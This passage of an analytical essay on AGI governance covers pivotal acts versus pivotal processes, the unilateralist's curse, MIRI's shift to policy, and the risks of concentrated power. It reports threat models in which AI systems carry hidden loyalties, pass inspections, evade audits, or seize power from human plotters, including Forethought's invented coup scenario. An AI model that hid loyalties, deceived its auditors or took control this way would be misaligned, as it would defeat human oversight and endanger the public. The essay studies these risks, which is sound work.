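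Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse. People could use them against an AGI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a country building AGI unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build these weapons, partly because the AGI guiding an attack might be deceptive.

One reader replied that believers in pivotal acts are not committing a fallacy but have less hope that global institutions will listen. The reader added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. This is a fair reply, and it shifts the dispute from logic to politics. Step 3 is much easier to defend if no government will act in time than if good evidence would persuade several of them.

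### The pivotal process

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch named his alternative a "pivotal process", which achieves the same safety as a pivotal act but through many acts by many people and institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Creating the system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions.

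Critch, writing after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, agrees with him that there are no weak pivotal acts. But he draws the opposite conclusion: if any sufficient act is too dangerous for one actor to attempt, no actor should attempt one alone. He favors a process, which can change the world piece by piece, causes less alarm among rival laboratories and armed forces, and does not depend on staff who are willing to violate property rights and national borders. Such staff would also threaten their own employer, because someone who would burn other companies' GPUs for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AGI. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult and does not predict that humanity will succeed. He argues only that a process is safer and more practical than an act.

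Yudkowsky replied beneath the post, asking who would run the emitters, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to submit. He also asked who would control the drones if drones were to kill leaders who resisted. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these plans are, and that Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. Another commenter, who had worked on hardware and software systems, thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need a chemical warhead, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile into Russia or China.

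These objections succeed against the example. If each country controls the emitters on its own territory, a government can switch them off to protect its own AI project. If anyone else can overrule that government, they have the kind of power that pluralists want nobody to have. Critch asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough so that he could discuss how people might bring it about. He shows that many institutions could share the work of building it, but he does not settle who would command it.

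Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, questioned whether a process would be safer than a pivotal act. A policy can be safer because it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or because it makes disaster from any cause less likely. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but Bensinger argues that the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a careful laboratory that renounces pivotal acts makes its own project safer, but it does not make the world safer if a careless laboratory then destroys it.

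Bensinger has no objection to a pivotal process if it is the most promising option. But he worries that weak points would be harder to see in plans with many participants, and that such plans would slow down the most careful project when it most needed time for alignment. He also worries that if people treat pivotal acts as a villainous subject, those who privately believe one is necessary will stop discussing it and may improvise one at the last minute.

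He prefers the example of making thousands of fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy much less property than melting GPUs, but it would be a permanent global police force.

Another participant objected that the concept of a pivotal act excludes gradual improvement by definition. A programme that got a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously would not qualify, even if several such programmes together would be enough. The participant thought the underlying disagreement was about whether change comes smoothly or in jumps, and how likely disaster is by default.

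Whether a pivotal act reduces the risk of extinction depends on how likely extinction is without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the act has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise ends the danger. It would greatly improve humanity's prospects if the chance of extinction without it were 90 per cent, but would more than double the risk if that chance were 20 per cent. Yudkowsky and Bensinger hold views close to the first case, so Critch's warnings about office culture and frightened competitors were unlikely to change their minds much.

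### What DeepMind's researchers thought

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports how eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, graded Yudkowsky's arguments. Among the claims they disagreed with most was that a pivotal act is necessary. They accepted that somebody has to end the acute risk period, but not that a small number of actors must do it through one discrete, unilateral action.

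One commenter mostly agreed, but thought that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another was unsure because humans might be able to end the danger without an AGI. The strongest dissenter thought the picture of a tiny group saving the world was nearly backwards, because a tiny group wants to build an extremely dangerous AGI and most of humanity would prefer that it did not. This person therefore thought an AGI would be better used to explain the risks of misalignment or improve regulation.

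The researchers were more divided on Yudkowsky's supporting claims. Some agreed that a weak system could not carry out a sudden, decisive act, while one thought there might be technical solutions that did not require a dangerous AI. The researchers were also unsure about his claim that the world cannot cooperate to avoid AGI. One suggested that an agreement among Western laboratories might be enough, or might at least delay AGI.

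The answers show that a person can accept much of Yudkowsky's account of the danger and still reject his remedy. They don't measure opinion across the field, since all eight respondents worked on one team, at a company that might have to carry out a pivotal act or might be its target.

### The unilateralist's curse

Critch's argument concerns what the plan does to people's motives. A different problem, the unilateralist's curse, would remain even if every laboratory were calm, honest and altruistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model it mathematically. Suppose that a step is in fact harmful, that any of *N* well-meaning actors can take it alone, and that each has an independent probability *q* of wrongly judging it to be good. It goes ahead if even one of them makes this mistake, so the probability that somebody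 acts is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With *q* = 0.05 and *N* = 10, this is about 40 per cent, although each actor has a 95 per cent chance of judging correctly. With 20 actors it is about 64 per cent.

Bostrom and his colleagues derive *q* from errors in the actors' estimates of the step's value. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, *q* is about 16 per cent, and four actors are enough to bring the chance of a mistake to about half. The group goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

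For a pivotal act, *N* would be small, since only a few projects would have an AGI in time. But *q* might be large, because nobody could rehearse the act. If three laboratories each had an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that their plan would work, the chance that at least one of them went ahead would be 49 per cent. But laboratories read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes probably overlap, which would bring the chance closer to 20 per cent.

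The unilateralist's curse also supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis, since it applies to launching an AGI. But he would prevent a mistaken launch with another unilateral step, and the people who took it could be just as mistaken.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group is no longer biased towards acting. Its members could share what they know, hold a vote, or defer to an existing institution while still disagreeing with it. If they cannot communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where the step is as likely to be good as bad, an actor should go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two actors, or 1 standard deviation when there are four.

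The curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block a good initiative. If a treaty needs ten governments to agree, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that it fails is again 40 per cent. A pivotal process that needs every major state to take part is exposed to this error.

Some historical evidence counts against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks who acted against the wishes of nearly everyone else. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his peers would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so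 the curse could have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

The historical record is a poor guide to pivotal acts because nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone. It includes only mistakes that people survived, such as the grazier Thomas Austin's introduction of rabbits to Australia in 1859, after which they became the country's most reviled pest.

### MIRI turns to governments

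MIRI no longer puts its main hope in an aligned AI that stops the others. MIRI said in its January 2024 strategy update that until recently it had "much more hope in finding some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation" than in an international agreement.

Technical work had gone badly. By 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research programme they began in 2017 had "largely failed". Politics, however, looked more promising than they had expected. The release of ChatGPT had made people more willing to discuss extinction, and Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked attendees to estimate the chance of doomsday.

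MIRI's new aim was "some international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI" until people understood such systems much better and could keep them away from reckless users. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expressed more hope that governments would "hit the brakes on frontier AI development for a very long time". In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI's objective was to persuade major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research.

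MIRI thought its new strategy of policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented in the January update, arguing that MIRI could contribute more in the long run through technical research that supported regulation.

MIRI also did not want the halt to last forever, since it would regard a future without superintelligence as an enormous tragedy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believed that people should first enhance their own minds and leave alignment to their more intelligent successors. Yudkowsky had always included human enhancement in his list of pivotal acts, so the two men still wanted a decisive change, but no longer through a lone AGI project.

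MIRI now agrees with Critch that governments and other institutions should do the work together. But in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the powerful would only cause delay unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. Such a halt would have to bind every country, so MIRI has to answer the question Yudkowsky asked Critch about countries that refuse.

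## Why pluralists refuse concentrated power

An authority that could force any country to join a halt would have to be stronger than every country. Pluralists give four reasons for refusing anyone that much power. A bad authority might never fall. People do not trust any particular body with the job. Those in charge could use the system to seize power for themselves, and a misaligned AI could capture it.

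### A tyranny that never falls

Lock-in is a political order, or a set of values, that nobody can change any more. Buterin discusses it in *My techno-optimism* using the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". An emperor could not watch every district, and local officials carried out his orders in their own way. Buterin admits that this sometimes left local strongmen free to rob people. But it also limited the harm a bad emperor could do and gave his opponents somewhere to hide and regroup.

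Buterin thinks technology is removing limits on concentrated power. He partly attributes the totalitarian empires of the 1940s to modern transport, which made distance matter less. AI could make the limits of human attention matter less too, because software can interpret what cameras and phones record about everyone. He notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar methods would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country.

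Rulers have also needed willing soldiers. Buterin credits people in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust. He quotes a pseudonymous writer, 0xAlpha, who argues that even the worst rulers have had to justify a war before anyone would fight it. A dictator with a robot army would not have to, and could launch an invasion within hours of getting drunk and losing his temper.

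The comparison with OpenAI is the weakest part of this argument. OpenAI's customers want what it sells, while a government's opponents try to evade it. The company's 500 employees relied on thousands of people outside it who made its chips and supplied its electricity, and who could have refused. The point about soldiers is stronger, since regimes have fallen when their troops would not shoot.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) had examined the danger of lasting tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In draft extracts in Econlib (2005), Caplan treats succession as the main factor in how long a totalitarian state survives. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. Like Bostrom, Caplan thought that free neighbours restrain a bad regime. One reader of the draft mentioned ancient Egypt, where a despotic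 state lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure, and wondered what the subjects of a world government would have to compare it with. Egypt is a loose parallel, since its dynasties fell many times.

AI might free tyrants from depending on loyal heirs to continue their policies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns that coup leaders could have AI systems preserve and pursue their goals far into the future.

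A regime could last a very long time without being invulnerable. If it had a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of surviving for a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. If surveillance and robot soldiers reduced that annual chance to 0.1 per cent, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving that long.

Caplan guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more, which is about half a per cent per century if the risk is spread evenly. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, also describes the outcome as unlikely because it requires several improbable steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This is reassuring about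 the world as it is, but a world authority created to prevent AI takeover would make the first step much easier, because a tyrant would only have to capture an existing institution.

Extinction is permanent too, so permanence alone doesn't show that tyranny is worse. A tyranny leaves people alive, and even a very stable one might eventually fall. Caplan had an easier choice than Buterin because he was not much afraid of AI. Of the dangers in the book, only nuclear war made him hesitate. He warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and suggested that "unification itself is the greater threat". He also argued from the history of totalitarianism that people underrate inaction, since many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich anyway. But that lesson applies to problems that people can survive while they wait,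 so anyone who accepts that AI could kill everyone needs a better reason to leave the danger unpoliced.

### A job nobody trusts anyone to do

Buterin thinks that many plans for AI safety lead to a minimal world government, whether or not their supporters intend it. One example is the "multinational AGI consortium" (MAGIC), which would try to build superintelligence on behalf of several countries. If it succeeded, it would have a natural path to governing the world. His main practical objection is that people do not seem to trust any specific institution with such power.

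His evidence comes from nine polls that he ran on social media in November 2023. He asked his followers whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, they would rather let a single group monopolise it with a ten-year head start or delay it for everyone by ten years. As *My techno-optimism* explains, he asked this on three platforms about each of three possible monopolists: a corporation, a government and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

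Buterin acknowledges that each poll was small but thinks the uniform result makes up for that, which is only partly true. If respondents had chosen at random, delay would have had a 1 in 512 chance of winning all nine polls, so the result is unlikely to be noise. But respondents had chosen to follow the founder of Ethereum, and many of them presumably share his dislike of central control. Polling a similar audience on another platform does not remove any such bias.

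The polls are better evidence about differences within that audience. Buterin's followers rejected a multinational body as well as a company, which suggests that they objected to monopoly itself. The wording left out the option of no restriction, so the results do not show that anybody wanted a delay for its own sake. The scale of the vote surprised Buterin, and he worried that people had become too cautious, because he thinks that even a decade's delay to a useful technology is extremely harmful.

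Surveys of the American public support some of his argument. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others, which is close to how the pluralist ranks the dangers. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted to keep it under human control, but they had little confidence in either political party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of the voters in another survey opposed companies building superintelligence at all.

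Other answers fit his argument less well. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so most respondents accept some kind of authority over AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, so a ten-year delay might be less popular with the public than with Buterin's followers. None of these surveys seems to have offered his choice between monopoly and delay. All of them were also American, whereas a world authority would need the consent of people everywhere. Buterin has suggested imagining that a dice roll will decide which major government takes over the world. People who could tolerate their own government in that role might feel differently if the winner could be Russia, China or the United States.

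A delay also needs someone to enforce it. If one country carries on during the ten years, everyone else gives it the head start they refused to give a monopolist. The outright research ban that Buterin raises as a possibility might exempt medicine and require developers to open-source any models that remain legal. That requirement would reduce the profit motive and make access more equal. But inspectors would still have to look for banned research, and somebody would have to act on what they found.

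The enforcers would still have less power than a monopolist. They could forbid a superintelligence without owning one, so they would lack the most dangerous means of making their power permanent. Buterin is only partly reassured by this, because an institution strong enough to stop companies and states from building something worth trillions of dollars would attract people who want to ban other things, such as the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, which he supports. His polls show that his audience preferred one restriction to another, but not that either could work without a powerful enforcer.

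### What a few people could do with AI

Pluralists' distrust is harder to dismiss because abuse may not require an unusually wicked government with millions of helpers. Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs, a dictator can carry on without them.

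The report describes three ways this could happen. The simplest is open loyalty. An army in a hurry might buy robots instructed to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. If the head of state then gave an illegal order, the robots might carry it out.

The chief executive of an AI company could also tell its AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would help build the following generation and pass the loyalty on. Eventually, they might be designing or controlling weapons for an army that did not know of their loyalty. Inspecting the models when the army buys them could be too late, because they might already be skilled at passing inspections.

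The third way is exclusive access. A few people might have much better AI than anyone else for hacking, designing weapons and planning political strategy. They could take over military robots built by others or secretly make their own. They might not need a whole army, since a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when those battalions could stop other units from intervening. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

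One of its invented scenarios combines all three. In 2030, the United States puts all its frontier AI work into a single project under a Dr Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He has them hide a loyalty to him in every later system, including those the army uses. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state. He had not planned a coup at first but was afraid that the Pentagon would misuse his technology, and that kind of motive might also persuade someone to carry out a pivotal act.

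These mechanisms are plausible, but they are supported mostly by argument. Forethought said in 2025 that all three required AI far more capable than existed at the time. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10 per cent. This is his personal judgement about a seizure of power in one country, which is less extreme than Caplan's thousand-year world tyranny. But a coup in the country with the best AI could spread to other countries if that country had become strong enough to dominate them.

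Solving alignment would not remove the danger of concentrated power and could increase it, because an AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would be an ideal tool for seizing power. Someone who comes to expect that alignment will be solved can therefore become less worried about AI takeover and more worried about tyranny.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies these concerns to a smaller version of central control, in which the West merges its leading AI projects into one. The paper describes it as very unclear whether a merger would be good, but its best guess is that a merger would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

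If Western AI companies merged into a single project, they would no longer race one another, and the project would probably have better security against theft. But China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the results, so a merger could raise or lower the risk of takeover. It would more clearly concentrate power, because the project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct and a commercial reason to sell good AI to everyone else. The project would also be closer to the government, since there is only one president to oversee it, and the two would be less able to check each other.

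The later report adds that a single project would make secret loyalties harder to find. Nobody outside would have AI good enough to audit it, and if it audited itself, the AIs doing the audit might be disloyal too. If several projects were about equally advanced, each could supply AIs to monitor the others'. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Buterin has a similar worry about a single company, and in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he objects to safety-minded laboratories that race for a lead.

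With more centres of power, there are more places where a coup could start. Suppose a single project has a 10 per cent chance of being used for a coup. If attempts were independent, five projects would carry a lower total risk only if the chance for each were below about 2.1 per cent. Forethought thinks rivals would make each attempt much less likely to succeed, but it accepts that a serious risk would remain even with several equally capable companies.

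Spreading the technology more widely could be even worse. In "The Case for Tyranny", the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) observes that the more powerful a technology is for good purposes, the more powerful it usually is for bad ones. If technology keeps growing more powerful for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. Rival centres of power do not remove this danger, or that of Bostrom's "easy nukes", because a lone attacker does not have to defeat them. Pluralists therefore need some way to defend against small groups, and Buterin hopes defensive technology will provide it.

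### One target for a hostile AI

Central control meant to protect people from a misaligned AI could make it easier for that AI to take over. An AI facing many governments, armies and data centres would have to defeat or deceive a large number of them. If one institution had already brought them under a single system of command, the AI could concentrate on that system.

A misaligned AI might gain power through a human coup instead of attacking. Forethought describes plotters who use an AI without realising that it is misaligned. Their coup succeeds for a while, and then the AI takes power from them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, says this would be easy because people who stage a coup with AI have to trust it with the decisive tasks and cannot easily use other people to control it. The commenter adds that if the AI hands power back to the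 plotters afterwards, this is some evidence that alignment worked.

A legitimate authority might make the same mistake more slowly. Like Bostrom's Panopticon, it would have to rely on AI to watch the whole world, and human staff would struggle to check the results. If all its systems came from one developer, a single hidden flaw could affect all of them. Forethought makes this point about robot armies, where a few shared vulnerabilities might let a hacker control most of the robots.

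Whether several centres of power would be safer than one depends on how many a hostile AI needs to capture to take over. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each centre, independently of the others. With a single world authority, the chance of takeover is 10 per cent. With five centres, the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent if the AI has to capture at least three, but rises to 41 per cent if capturing any one is enough.

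The last figure represents premise 2 of the argument for a singleton, that one misaligned superintelligence anywhere is enough. Someone who accepts that premise will not think more centres help, while someone who rejects it will see the single authority as a needless weakness. The calculation also assumes that the centres fail independently. If all five buy their AI from the same company, a flaw that compromises one may compromise the rest.

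Designers could build safeguards into a central body. Forethought's suggestions include several suppliers for military AI, orders that take effect only after several officials approve them, and human-controlled off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgement. Separate teams could handle different stages of development. They could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places and check regularly that nobody had altered it. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share its models with private companies to adapt and sell. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) attempts an international design, although its author regards it as work in progress.

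These measures would help, and most of them divide power inside the institution much as pluralists want to divide it outside. But the institution can undo them. A company that stops sharing its AI loses customers to its rivals, whereas a monopoly would lose very little. Forethought argues that checks on a single project would be easier to reverse than competition, because they would be a matter of policy. It found no plan that convincingly explained what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had become hugely powerful. The safeguards also work better against dishonest officials than against a superintelligence, which might persuade several officials as easily as one.

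### Weighing takeover against tyranny

The objections show that concentrated power is dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than the alternative. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, explains that such a government would reduce most other large risks, but that a stable worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential risk.

The choice therefore depends on at least four probabilities: the chance of takeover and the chance of lasting tyranny, each with and without a central authority. In the invented figures below, an authority reduces takeover risk by 60 per cent, and tyranny has a 5 per cent chance of arising without one. A tyranny that an AI later captures counts as a takeover, so the two risks can be added.

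| Case | Many centres of power: takeover + tyranny | One authority: takeover + tyranny | Lower total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High takeover risk, risky authority | 50% + 5% = 55% | 20% + 20% = 40% | One authority |
| Low takeover risk, risky authority | 10% + 5% = 15% | 4% + 20% = 24% | Many centres |
| Low takeover risk, well-checked authority | 10% + 5% = 15% | 4% + 8% = 12% | One authority |
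| High takeover risk, very risky authority | 50% + 5% = 55% | 20% + 45% = 65% | Many centres |

The first two rows differ only in the takeover risk, and that difference changes which policy is better. In the third row, better checks on the authority reverse the result again. In the fourth, even a 50 per cent risk of takeover does not justify an authority that is nearly as likely to become a tyranny.

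The totals treat the two disasters as equally bad, which many people would dispute. If tyranny is *w* times as bad as takeover, the authority is the better choice when

reduction in takeover risk > *w* × increase in tyranny risk.

In the first row, the authority reduces takeover risk by 30 percentage points and adds 15 points of tyranny risk, so it is better unless tyranny is more than twice as bad as takeover. In the second, it reduces takeover risk by 6 points and adds the same 15 points of tyranny risk, so it is better only if tyranny is less than two-fifths as bad as takeover.

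Most people would probably put *w* below 1 if takeover means extinction, since the subjects of a tyranny might still have lives worth living and some hope of change. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (Davidson, 2025) gives reasons for a higher *w*. An AI that seized power would probably have alien values, because its training had failed, but a human who did so would probably be ruthless and might be vengeful or sadistic. Current models have learned some of their better traits from human writing, although future training may put more weight on getting things done.

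Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of takeover risk. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent, and the survey average that Buterin cites is 5 to 10 per cent, so both are near the second row. Forethought acknowledges that a high enough risk of takeover could outweigh its concern about power, but doubts that the risk is that high. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is likely unless someone intervenes, so he would find even the first row too optimistic about a world without an authority.

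The table is also based on the assumption that an authority would reduce takeover risk. It might not, if it provoked a faster race with a country outside its control or gave a hostile AI a single system to capture. If the risk of takeover stayed the same, the authority would be the worse choice in every row.

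## Should a safety-minded company seek the lead?

Some people who want to concentrate power for the sake of safety would rather entrust it to a company than to a world authority. They want a company that takes the danger seriously to build the strongest AI first and use its lead to make that AI safe. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long written about AI risk, defended this idea as a fallback in his autumn 2026 essay "Against SURA". Buterin replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*, with what he called medium confidence. Much of the reply accuses Alexander, whom Buterin has admired since he was a teenager, of abandoning principles that Buterin learned from him.

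### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a pause in AI development that everyone joins, including governments. Under his fallback, Plan C, the companies most worried about alignment would use their lead over rivals to pause and work on it. They would then release the resulting AI "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtake them.

Buterin summarises Plan C in four steps:

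1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that do not.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. There may be only one such company.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it just before the other companies catch up.

Alexander and Buterin emphasize different steps of the plan. Alexander later described his second choice as a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves, which is Buterin's step 2. Buterin begins with step 1, the race for the lead. Alexander can fairly say that he prefers the pause, but the plan also needs step 1, because a company without a lead has no time to pause.

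SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the name Alexander coined for a position he opposes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. The definition has three parts. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect others to race on. Their employees should resign, whatever their role and however much better their employer is than its competitors. Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for anyone else. Buterin mostly discusses the employees, who would leave a lab if they think its work may end the world, and would tell governments and the media why.

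As Mowshowitz reconstructs his case against SURA, Alexander thinks people should try for Plan A, a global pause, but will probably not get one. In many of the futures where humanity survives, it is therefore because Plan C worked, and Plan C needs careful people inside the leading companies. Even if Plan A's chances improved when all of these people resigned, their leaving would ruin the chances of Plan C, which might have to replace it. Alexander also doubts that SURA helps Plan A.

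Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists common criticisms of a published plan called Plan A, including that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Anthropic, a leading AI company, shares part of Alexander's worry. In June 2026 it called for developers to establish a way to slow down or pause, but warned that a company slowing down alone could make things less safe if less cautious ones carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

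In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) makes the argument in economic terms. Precautions such as extra monitoring and delayed releases cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and all of them would take more risks. Decker is much less worried than Alexander because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, but he says his views are independent of the company.

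Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who believes some combination of four things: that alignment is almost hopeless under Plan C, that racing to superintelligence is wrong whatever the consequences, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz considers these important arguments for SURA but not the only possible ones. He is unsure about the first and broadly sympathetic to the second, and he thinks resigning and raising the alarm obviously has an effect. He agrees that Plan A may well fail, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C, and thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

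That last judgement is right about many individual decisions. Someone can campaign for a treaty while a colleague stays at a laboratory and works on alignment. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes a related point against sorting people into those who want to race safely and those who don't want to race, and compares plans instead. But a company's leaders cannot avoid the choice, because each month they either train a stronger model or don't.

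### Whether the rule works when everyone follows it

Buterin's main objection is moral, and he takes its premises from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. One premise is that a good rule of conduct would make the world better if everybody followed it. Alexander also used to distinguish between symmetric weapons, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones, which work better for good people. Violence is symmetric because a bad person's punch hurts as much as a good person's. Logical debate is asymmetric because, at least under ideal conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence.

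Racing to build powerful AI is a symmetric weapon, because the lead goes to whoever has the most chips, money and talented staff, whatever their values. Buterin compares Plan C with the view of an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his own side to dominate. Buterin finds Alexander's version wiser and better intentioned, but thinks both amount to the same instruction, that we should get there first because we are the good ones.

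He adds that people on both sides of a conflict often have good reasons to believe they are right. If so, someone who imposes a sincere idea of justice on others may do as much damage as someone who is selfish. A laboratory in Beijing could believe as sincerely as one in San Francisco that its own lead best protects the world.

If several laboratories adopt Plan C, each may see a competitor's greater speed or weaker safeguards as a danger to the public and respond by racing harder. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports this as one of Buterin's central objections. Critch had made a similar prediction about laboratories that planned pivotal acts.

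Buterin also expects the group of trusted people to shrink, because a laboratory that must protect its lead has reason to keep secrets and to define ever more narrowly who counts as responsible. He fears that a few executives, policy advisers and officials would end up making the decisions about superintelligence. He also fears that people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim to the benefits, since national schemes for sharing wealth could leave out most of the world (EconoTimes, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, 2026). These concerns are partly why he sympathises with laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that let anyone download their models.

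Outsiders do not seem ready to trust companies as much as Plan C requires. Olson (2026) argues in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that most people accept the need for oversight of AI, but few trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. This distrust also hurts Plan A, because governments have to believe a warning before they act on it. But Plan C depends more on companies being trustworthy than a pause with inspectors does.

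Buterin's test, which assumes that everyone obeys the rule, does not distinguish Alexander's full rule from SURA. Alexander's rule is to seek a pause that includes everyone, and to use a lead only if that fails. If every laboratory and government followed it sincerely, they would all pause and nobody would need the fallback. Everyone would also stop under SURA, so both rules pass. They lead to different actions only when some people follow them and others don't, and Alexander is asking what conscientious people should do in that situation.

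But Buterin could reply that laboratories will not agree on who the conscientious people are, so each would follow the fallback, believing the others had made it necessary. Alexander concedes that the safety-minded companies might fail to arrange a pause among themselves.

### Ukraine, militias and doomsday machines

Alexander answered Buterin by objecting to surrender. He had never suggested, he said, that people who fail to reach a bargain should then pressure the better side to give up. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes four comparisons from his reply:

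- Alexander thinks both main American parties lie and contain many bad people, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He would not ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race.
- War is evil, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or good manufacturers to stop supplying it.
- He would welcome a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons, but no country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs.
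- He hates Twitter and wishes nobody used it, but if all the honest people left, bad people would dominate public debate.

Pace responds with comparisons of his own. In one, the reader governs Mexico and learns that drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the state. A second group is arming to overthrow the state first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops one group, Pace asks, should it reward the other? In another, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction. The first wants to take power from the reader's country, and the second wants to take that power first and then disempower its rival. In a third, a social media platform is so addictive that it kills its users, and a competitor plans to be just as deadly until it has attracted everybody and can make itself safe. Finally, he imagines working at an AI safety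 company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upright and slightly more careful than the competition.

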